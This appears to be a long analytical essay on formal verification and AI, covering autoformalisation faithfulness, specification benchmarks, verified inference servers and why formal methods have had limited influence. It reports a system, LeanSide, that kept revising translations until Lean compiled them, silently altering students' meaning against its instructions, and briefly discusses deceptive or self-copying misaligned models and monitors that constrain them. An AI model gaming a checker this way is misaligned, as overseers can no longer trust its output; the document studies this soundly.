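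The tools may be an obstacle. A verifier usually turns code and its specification into mathematical statements that must all be true. In a June 2026 talk, the developers of Lean acknowledged that doing this inside proof assistants "has not scaled so far". Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* adds that researchers have dozens of incompatible formal descriptions of what C programs mean, so a proof made with one set of tools seldom works with another.

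Donaldson leads Keystone, a cybersecurity project funded by ARIA, with colleagues at Imperial and the Swiss university EPFL. The team wants to verify the software that runs a trained language model and sends its answers to users.

This software is large and complicated, but its specification is unusually clear. A language model's next token is an exact mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A fast server takes shortcuts, such as reusing earlier work when two requests begin with the same words. Keystone's proof would have to show that these shortcuts do not change the result. The project started recently and has no results yet.

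Verified optimisation works in a similar way, because the slow program can serve as the specification for the fast one. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) reports that AI agents can already produce such optimisations for single Lean functions and for whole applications.

### What a good specification is worth

Most software has no such ready-made specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters using 500 real bug reports about Python software. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the bugs when it had no formal specification and 95.1% when the researchers gave it a correct one. When it had to write its own specification and verify its fix against it, it did no better than with no specification.

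Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit by other models. The most common flaw was that a specification covered just part of the required behaviour.

One of the bug reports concerns a chart whose edges cut off part of the data. The benchmark's specification requires every data point to lie inside the chart and each side of the chart's boundary to line up with at least one data point. Without the second requirement, a program could satisfy the specification by drawing an enormous chart with the data in a tiny area in the middle.

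Ma and colleagues could write good specifications partly because they already had the correct fix. They checked, for example, that each specification rejected both the original faulty code and versions of the corrected code with small deliberate errors. A developer with a new bug has only the faulty code. The researchers say that even their checks cannot guarantee that a specification matches what someone meant in ordinary language.

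### How translations change the meaning

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates informal mathematics or requirements into a formal language. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates the danger with two plausible but wrong Lean translations of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a compact set is bounded and includes its end points.)

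The first statement is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point, and a function on an empty set has no maximum. A prover would fail to prove it, so somebody would probably notice.

The second puts two phrases in the wrong order. The correct theorem says that there is one point x where the function is at least as high as at every point y. The faulty version says:

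For every y in the set, there is an x in the set with f(y) ≤ f(x).

This is true of any function, because x can be y itself. A model could prove it immediately, Lean would accept the proof, and a hurried reader might think the original theorem had a verified proof. In a pilot study for the same paper, 19% of one system's translations of graduate-level mathematics changed the meaning.

The meaning of a mathematical statement can also depend on the surrounding text and on unwritten conventions, as Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*. For example, some textbooks count 0 as a natural number and others don't, so the same sentence can need two translations.

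Revising a proof until Lean accepts it makes AI-written proofs more reliable, but the same process can make translations less faithful. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged that it changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean rejected the faithful translation, so the system kept revising it until it compiled, silently correcting the student's mistake. It did this despite being instructed to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

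A company's requirements can contain similar mistakes. If a requirement contradicts itself, the most useful response is to tell the company, but a system that tries only to satisfy the compiler may invent a consistent requirement instead.

### Error rates

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares how often translations into Lean compile with how often they keep the original meaning. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by the paper's own agent, but an AI judge found that only 57.7% meant the same as the original. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap to real translation errors, and most of the rest to the judge being too strict. Lean's error messages helped the agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled because of them had the wrong meaning.

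Newer models appear to make fewer such errors. The judge rejected 54 translations by two more recent models, and a review found translation errors in only 4 of them.

The evidence for software is less encouraging. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) finds that more capable models write specifications for C programs that a verification tool is more likely to accept, but that aren't proportionally more faithful. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) finds that agents are less likely to write correct specifications for harder problems. Some of their specifications would allow incorrect code, and others would reject correct code. The first kind is more dangerous, because the second at least makes the proof fail.

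### Translating back into English

A person who can't read Lean could ask a second model to translate the formal statement back into English and compare the result with the original request. *FormalRx* (2026) warns that this second translation can hide errors and make a wrong formal statement appear to match the request.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by withholding the original request from the translator. In one example, a program should remove the first element of a list, but its specification keeps everything except the last element. The translator's output described the program as removing the last element, and a separate model detected the mismatch with the request.

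The team tested this method on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal statements. In 182 pairs, a Dafny specification did not match the request, yet the code passed verification every time. The method caught 94.5% of these mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the Dafny specifications that matched. On Lean statements, it caught 88.4% of the mismatches.

Suppose a company has 1,000 AI-written specifications and 100 of them are wrong. At the Dafny rates, the method would flag about 95 of the faulty specifications and 75 of the good ones. People would have to review about 170 specifications instead of 1,000, but five or six faulty ones would still get through. More could well get through in practice, because the Dafny examples were short textbook programs with planted errors, and a model's own misunderstandings may be harder to spot.

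With the study's strongest judge, a single prompt that included both texts and a list of common errors did almost as well. This suggests that better models will make checking easier, whichever method people use.

### From informal to formal specifications

If AI systems write most formal specifications, some properties should move from Dougherty's informal category to his formal one. For example, a hospital might require that no patient's records appear in an answer to another patient. A model could translate this into a rule about records, owners and recipients, and the hospital's engineers could check a page of definitions instead of writing them.

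Translating proofs into a formal language helps less with the theorems in the previous section. A model could probably put the off-switch theorem into Lean, and the checker would then catch mistakes like the one in the early debate preprint. But the theorem would still be about a robot that maximises U, which nobody can measure for a real person or find in a trained network, so the safety of an actual machine would be as hard to specify as before.

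Mathematics is an easier case because its terms already have exact definitions. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs might contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, readers can rely on Lean to check the proof, but they still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean matches the one in the manuscript.

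In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the distance between what a user wants and what a program does the "intent gap", and considers closing it the main challenge for AI-written software. One method he surveys uses test cases to work out interactively what the user means. Almost anyone could say whether sorting 3, 1, 3 should produce an empty list, though few could find the flaw in a formal definition of sorting. This works for behaviour that people can recognise, but it would work less well for the slow loss of independence described earlier, because no single example shows it.

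Galois predicts that if proofs become easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and "then find that we're stuck", because no AI system can tell us what we want. "Quickly" may be too optimistic, since Vero includes ten projects that no agent could complete. But the rest of the prediction fits the evidence so far. HighVoltage and Keystone both chose software with a clear specification, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained from verification only when someone else supplied the specification.

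According to the same article, better tools might make specification available to hundreds of millions of people, as they have done for programming, which is also a way of saying exactly what we want. People would still have to decide what they want.

### What a verified server proves about its model

Even without a full specification of safe behaviour, AI companies can verify the software around their models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres designed to protect trained models from the most capable foreign governments. They would keep parts of the system strictly separate, use hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, and rely on formal methods for the most important components. RAND says they are feasible now but recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response, because their limited connections and fixed software make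 them unsuitable for most other uses.

Such a building would make it harder for a spy to steal a model's weights or secretly alter them. Keystone addresses more everyday threats, such as an attacker who crashes the service or a fault that lets one customer see another's data. These protections also help with alignment indirectly, because a company that has tested a model thoroughly needs to know that its customers are using that same model, unaltered. Strict separation could also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself to another computer, though only by the routes the design covers.

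None of these proofs describes the model's goals. Keystone's specification requires the server to compute exactly the function that the weights define. If training has produced a model that deceives its users, a perfectly verified server will still deliver the model's deceptive answers.

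## Why have formal methods experts had little influence on AI development?

In his 2021 post, Dougherty distinguished between a theory of safe AI and the products that companies sell. Theorists can solve a problem on paper, and companies can then ignore the solution or implement it badly. He illustrated this with a story set in 2045, in which theorists understand alignment eight years before anyone publishes a formal specification of their method.

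During those eight years, companies in the story build the method into products that run large organisations with little oversight. Their engineers can implement the theory but don't understand why it matters. Under commercial pressure, they write software that hides its errors by falling back on a cruder method when the new one fails, instead of stopping. The products mostly do what their makers promised, but people get worse at supervising them. Some members of IEEE, a professional body that publishes engineering standards, want to write a standard but can't find enough people with the right expertise, and nobody uses the formal specification when it finally appears.

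Dougherty's story has three premises: theorists will find a solution, companies will not implement it rigorously by default, and a verification expert can change that. He considered the last the weakest, because an expert can publish a paper but cannot make companies adopt it. He also thought it optimistic to assume that companies would use a theory of safety at all.

The story would go better if the specification appeared a year after the theory and before the products, because IEEE could then publish a standard in time. AI-written proofs might shorten the delay, but companies would still have to want the result. Dougherty suggested that a start-up or non-profit could promote the method and make its tools easier to use. But he warned that the languages and tools programmers use change at a "glacial pace", which may be too slow if AI advances quickly.

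### Too much proof and too few experts

In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes working mainly on formal methods for twelve years before he moved to software testing. A fellow student told him that nobody would ever use the techniques. Later, a colleague in formal methods advised him to leave the field if he wanted his work to have an impact.

He blames problems of scale, starting with the length of proofs. The main seL4 proofs have about 19 lines for every line of C, and CompCert's have more than five for every line of the compiler. One study of large verification projects suggests that a proof's length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as long would need a proof about four times as long. Progress is also hard to predict. A small step near the end may need an extra assumption, which the team must then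 add to every theorem that depends on that step.

AI companies have avoided this work partly because there are too few experts for them to hire quickly. Cost alone doesn't explain it. If an expert costs $500,000 a year, the 20 person-years behind seL4's proof would cost $10 million, and the largest AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, names the scarcity of qualified specialists as an obstacle to wider use of formal methods, and suggests that AI could soon help fill the gap.

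### Code that changes before the proof is finished

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a dedicated researcher might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it were sure to stay the same, but that real programs have to change. An AI company that releases several models a year may replace much of its software before such a proof is finished.

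Tools that automate more of the proof have a similar problem. Amazon has used one such tool, Dafny, heavily. Its solver searches for proofs by rules of thumb, and renaming a variable can change the search, so a proof that worked before may fail even though the program still does the same thing. Donaldson cites reports from Amazon that small, seemingly unrelated edits have broken proofs of production code. Engineers on the company's verified authorisation engine, which decides who may access what, said the problem worsened as the code grew and eventually delayed releases.

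A proof can stop working even when nobody has changed the program. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code for copying memory that Ochem had proved correct seven years earlier. A newer version of the prover searched differently and could no longer complete the proof. Ochem knew how to repair it, but he put it off for years because he could not justify spending several days on code that was already correct. In 2026 he gave the repair to an AI agent. Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells verification tools, so he has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

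### Two research cultures

Dougherty called formal verification and AI "two cultures of computer science". A machine learning researcher usually trains a network, measures how often it is right on a set of test examples, and publishes if the score improves. A verification researcher tries to prove that a statement about a program holds for every input, which may take a year for a small program. Dalrymple's count of papers at leading AI conferences suggests that researchers rarely combine the two kinds of work.

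Formal methods experts and AI developers also use different tools. A researcher who wants a network to give similar answers to similar inputs writes this requirement once as a penalty that training reduces, and again as a logical formula for a verifier. If the two versions differ slightly, she has trained the network for one property and is trying to prove another. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) proposes a single language for such requirements, which software would translate into both forms.

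Academic incentives make the gap harder to close. Connecting a proof method to the languages companies use requires building tools, but Donaldson says academic computer science undervalues this work, so it can be risky for a researcher's career.

### Tools that programmers would have to learn

Researchers often design a method for a small language invented for a paper. Real code uses features that such languages leave out, and it depends on libraries and build scripts. The team behind Coverity, a commercial tool that checks C code for bugs, found that parsing its customers' many dialects of C was a major obstacle before analysis could begin.

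Donaldson's own tool, GPUVerify, shows what can happen even when a team deals with these problems. It looks for data races in programs that run on GPUs, the graphics chips that also do most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Thousands of threads run the same program at once, and a data race occurs when two of them use the same memory location in no fixed order and at least one of them writes to it. For example, if each thread writes to the location with its own number and reads the next one, threads 4 and 5 race because thread 4 reads location 5 and thread 5 writes to it.

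With 1,024 threads, there are 523,776 pairs that might race. GPUVerify checks two arbitrary threads instead of every pair, using cautious assumptions about what the other threads do to shared memory. If those two cannot race, no pair can, so the program has no data races.

The tool handled most of the programs in public collections and found real races. But for some programs with loops, it needed facts about memory use that few GPU programmers could be expected to supply. When it could not infer those facts, it reported a possible race that looked just like a real one. Switching solvers could also greatly change how long a check took, often for no apparent reason. A programmer with a deadline could reasonably decide that testing was a better use of the time.

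### Hoare's admission

Tony Hoare, a pioneer of formal methods, concluded in 1995 that there was less need for them than he had expected. Ten years earlier, he and his colleagues had predicted that programmers would welcome any help that formal methods could give with large, safety-critical programs. Such programs had since become common, and some had failed, nearly always because of poor management or poor analysis of what the program should do. Hoare wrote that "the world just does not suffer significantly" from the problem his research had set out to solve.

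Buyers also tolerate faulty software. Yuriy Brun, a computer scientist who works on automatic proof, said in Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) that society expects all software to have bugs. A company that spends an extra year on a proof may lose customers to a rival that releases a product with a few faults and fixes them later.

Hoare's remark is less convincing now that so many programs are open to attack over the internet. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, and a bug affects one request in ten billion. Customers will trigger it about once every 100 days, and the owner may never notice. An attacker who finds the right request can send it at any time. Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that leading AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws very quickly, so rare bugs are more dangerous than they were in 1995.

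Hoare's diagnosis of why programs fail still fits alignment, though. He would have called a slightly wrong training goal a failure to analyse the requirements, and a proof that the code matches those requirements would not reveal the mistake. Dougherty gave Hoare's remark as one reason for his pessimism, but wondered whether Hoare would still make it after seeing the scale of modern software.

### Methods that spread instead

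Programmers have adopted several methods that use ideas from formal specification without requiring a proof about the whole program. One is property-based testing, which Hatfield-Dodds's library Hypothesis provides for Python. The programmer states a property, and the library generates many inputs to look for one that violates it. For the sorting program that returns nothing, the property might be that the output contains each number as often as the input does. The library could find that the list 3, 1, 3 fails, then try simpler lists until it reports a list containing only a single 0.

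The programmer gets this result within seconds. If the program changes, the same property still works and the library reruns the test. A pass does not rule out a rare failure, but each failure comes with a real input that she can try herself.

Donaldson moved to fuzzing, which also runs programs on random inputs. His project GraphicsFuzz tests the compilers that translate shaders, small programs that tell a GPU how to draw. By design, shading languages let different chips round numbers differently, so a shader has no single correct picture, and nobody could prove a compiler correct against such a loose standard. GraphicsFuzz instead changes a shader in ways that should not affect the picture, such as adding code that never runs. If the old and new versions produce clearly different pictures on the same chip, the compiler has a bug.

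The method found bugs in every combination of chip and driver that the team tried. One bug let a malicious web page opened on a Samsung phone capture the contents of other browser tabs. Google bought Donaldson's company in 2018 and used GraphicsFuzz to improve the tests that Android graphics drivers must pass.

Engineers also check designs without proving anything about the finished code. According to Thoughtworks' *Formal verification*, Amazon's cloud division has used TLA+ to check how its database DynamoDB copies data and handles failures, and found problems that ordinary tests might have missed. TLA+ is a language for describing a system's possible states and how it moves between them.

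Suppose a service stores each customer's file on machine A, confirms that the file is safe, and then copies it to machine B. A program called a model checker tries every order of events in a small version of this design. It finds that the file is lost if A breaks down after confirming it but before copying it. The engineers can fix the design by sending the confirmation only after B has its copy. They may still make mistakes in the code, but they have removed a fault that would have affected even a perfect implementation.

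Donaldson's group and engineers at Google did something similar for SPIR-V, a standard language for GPU programs. They wrote a small formal model of the language's confusing rules about loops and branches, and compared it with the written standard, the existing tests and the standard's checking program. Each disagreement revealed a mistake in the model or in at least one of the other three. The standard has since adopted the group's simpler rules, so a few experts changed how an industry describes its programs without writing a long proof.

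With all of these methods, people only have to write down a small part of what a system should do, and they get a useful answer early. Formal methods experts have probably had more influence through them than you would guess from the small number of fully verified programs, although people mostly adopted the habit of stating properties rather than proving them.

### Signs of change since 2025

The strongest sign that attitudes are changing is interest from people who pay for software. Jane Street, a trading firm, changed its mind about formal methods in 2026 and decided to build a team for them. But a trading firm bears much of the cost of its own bugs, so its decision is weak evidence about companies whose customers bear that cost.

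Investors have also become interested. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that the start-up &Truth has raised $70 million and another, Harmonic, $295 million. One of &Truth's founders is Clark Barrett, who helped develop the neural network verifier Reluplex. The magazine also reports that a researcher who later joined &Truth worked with colleagues on an AI tool that verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for under $500. A similar job had taken three specialists five months.

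The same article includes several warnings. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says his firm spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more faults in the verified code with its own tests. Apple verified a library of cryptographic code but has to be cautious about updating it because each review takes so long. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who both worked on seL4, warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are.

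AI security specialists now rank formal verification among their priorities. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. Participants ranked formal verification of security properties ninth for importance, behind a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI (first) and rules for what AI agents may do (third). Formal verification was not among the top six for cost-effectiveness, so participants may have thought it valuable but expensive.

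This ranking comes from a small, selected group, and some of the people behind the paper have a financial interest in it. One is a co-founder of Watertight AI, a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the paper acknowledges that its advice on formal verification aligns closely with the company's product. RAND told the independent reviewers about these conflicts of interest and asked them to check for any influence on the recommendations.

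RAND has also studied the software that AI companies run on. In June 2026 it published work by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure that software, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026).

Governments have supported the field for longer. In a DARPA experiment, experienced hackers could not break into flight control software built with formal methods, even though they started with privileged access. Brookings' *Formal methods as a path toward better cybersecurity* calls this outcome unusual and the methods behind it "frequently overlooked". DARPA now funds several related programmes, including one to translate old C code into the safer language Rust. The US Senate Armed Services Committee has directed the Secretary of Defense to develop a comprehensive strategy for formal methods. This support and ARIA's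 cybersecurity projects give experts steadier public funding, most of it for protecting ordinary software.

Charities may also contribute to formal methods experts' limited influence on AI development. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* says that several philanthropic organisations have asked how to fund formal methods before AI-enabled crime overwhelms the internet's defences.

### Influence on security, but not yet on alignment

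Nearly all of this new demand is for secure software. Attackers give companies a reason to pay for proofs, and a program that handles keys or messages often has a clear specification. Companies don't have the same reason to pay for a proof that a model has good goals, and there is no clear specification of good goals.

Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in a passage that Dougherty quotes. He thought formal verification could help people build secure systems and design parts of an AI system that definitely satisfy a formal contract. It seemed relevant to alignment, in his view, to work out what that contract should be, but he was less excited about better ways to prove that a system satisfies it. He also expected the technical problems of controlling AI to appear first in security. If he is right, verification experts who work on security may be among the first to encounter them.

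The AI Security Priorities agenda, by Gekker and colleagues, goes a little further than ordinary security. Its formal verification section includes mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous or unaligned actions, such as sending data out of a company without permission. Experts could use such mechanisms to limit what a misaligned system does, as the payment monitor does, but they would still have little say in how developers train the system or choose its goals.

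People choosing a career therefore have more reason to learn formal methods for AI security than they did in 2021. The benefit for alignment research is less clear. A commenter on his 2021 post, who had worked on both alignment and machine learning for verification, argued that most people who would be good at the verification work would do more good by working directly on alignment. The commenter thought this might change if many more people took up theoretical alignment research.

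AI may also change which skills employers want. Donaldson expects it to produce many people who know enough to use formal methods but fewer with deep expertise, because people learn partly by struggling with a problem before they get help. Companies would still need a few experts who can tell whether a theorem means what its readers think it means.

### What could a law or standard require?

Official documents mostly recommend formal methods or list them as an option. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls them the "gold standard" for software that must be highly reliable. *Closing the Software Understanding Gap* (2025), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, mentions them alongside artificial intelligence and game theory as ways to understand important software. The Atlantic Council's *Cybersecurity Strategy for the United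 States* (2026) proposes using them for software in critical infrastructure. Guillaume (2025), who runs a company that sells such tools, writes in *The State of Software Assurance 2025* that standards for cars and aircraft recommend rigorous methods such as formal verification.

A regulator could go further and require a proof, if it could specify the property to be proved. Under a law covering AI agents that spend customers' money, for example, the regulator could publish the $100 payment rule and require each company to submit a machine-checked proof that its payment monitor enforces the rule. Each company would also have to list its trusted base, show that the agent can't make payments without going through the monitor, and rerun the proof checker before each release.

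A law that only required companies to prove their AI systems "aligned" would not work, because the regulator could not specify which theorem to prove. Each company would write its own, and some might be as weak as the sorting specification that accepts an empty list. Such certificates could do harm. Dougherty quotes the researcher Greg Anderson's warning that people place great confidence in a verified system even when its specification omits some of the ways it could fail.

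Requiring a new proof for every release could also delay urgent repairs. *Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* gives the example of medical devices, whose makers are slow to fix security flaws partly because US regulators control their software updates. A standard could reduce this delay by allowing emergency repairs before the proof is finished and setting a deadline for it, though the guarantee would lapse until then.

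Dougherty thought the value of a public-spirited verification expert would depend on how strictly governments enforced such rules. He expected verification to have no leverage over AI companies without regulation, and ordinary pay to attract enough people to do the proofs if enforcement was strict. He thought people motivated by safety were needed most where rules were weak or missing, to build tools the market would not supply and to press for stronger rules. He also recommended combining technical skill with policy experience, so that someone who understands what a proof can show is present when officials write the standard.
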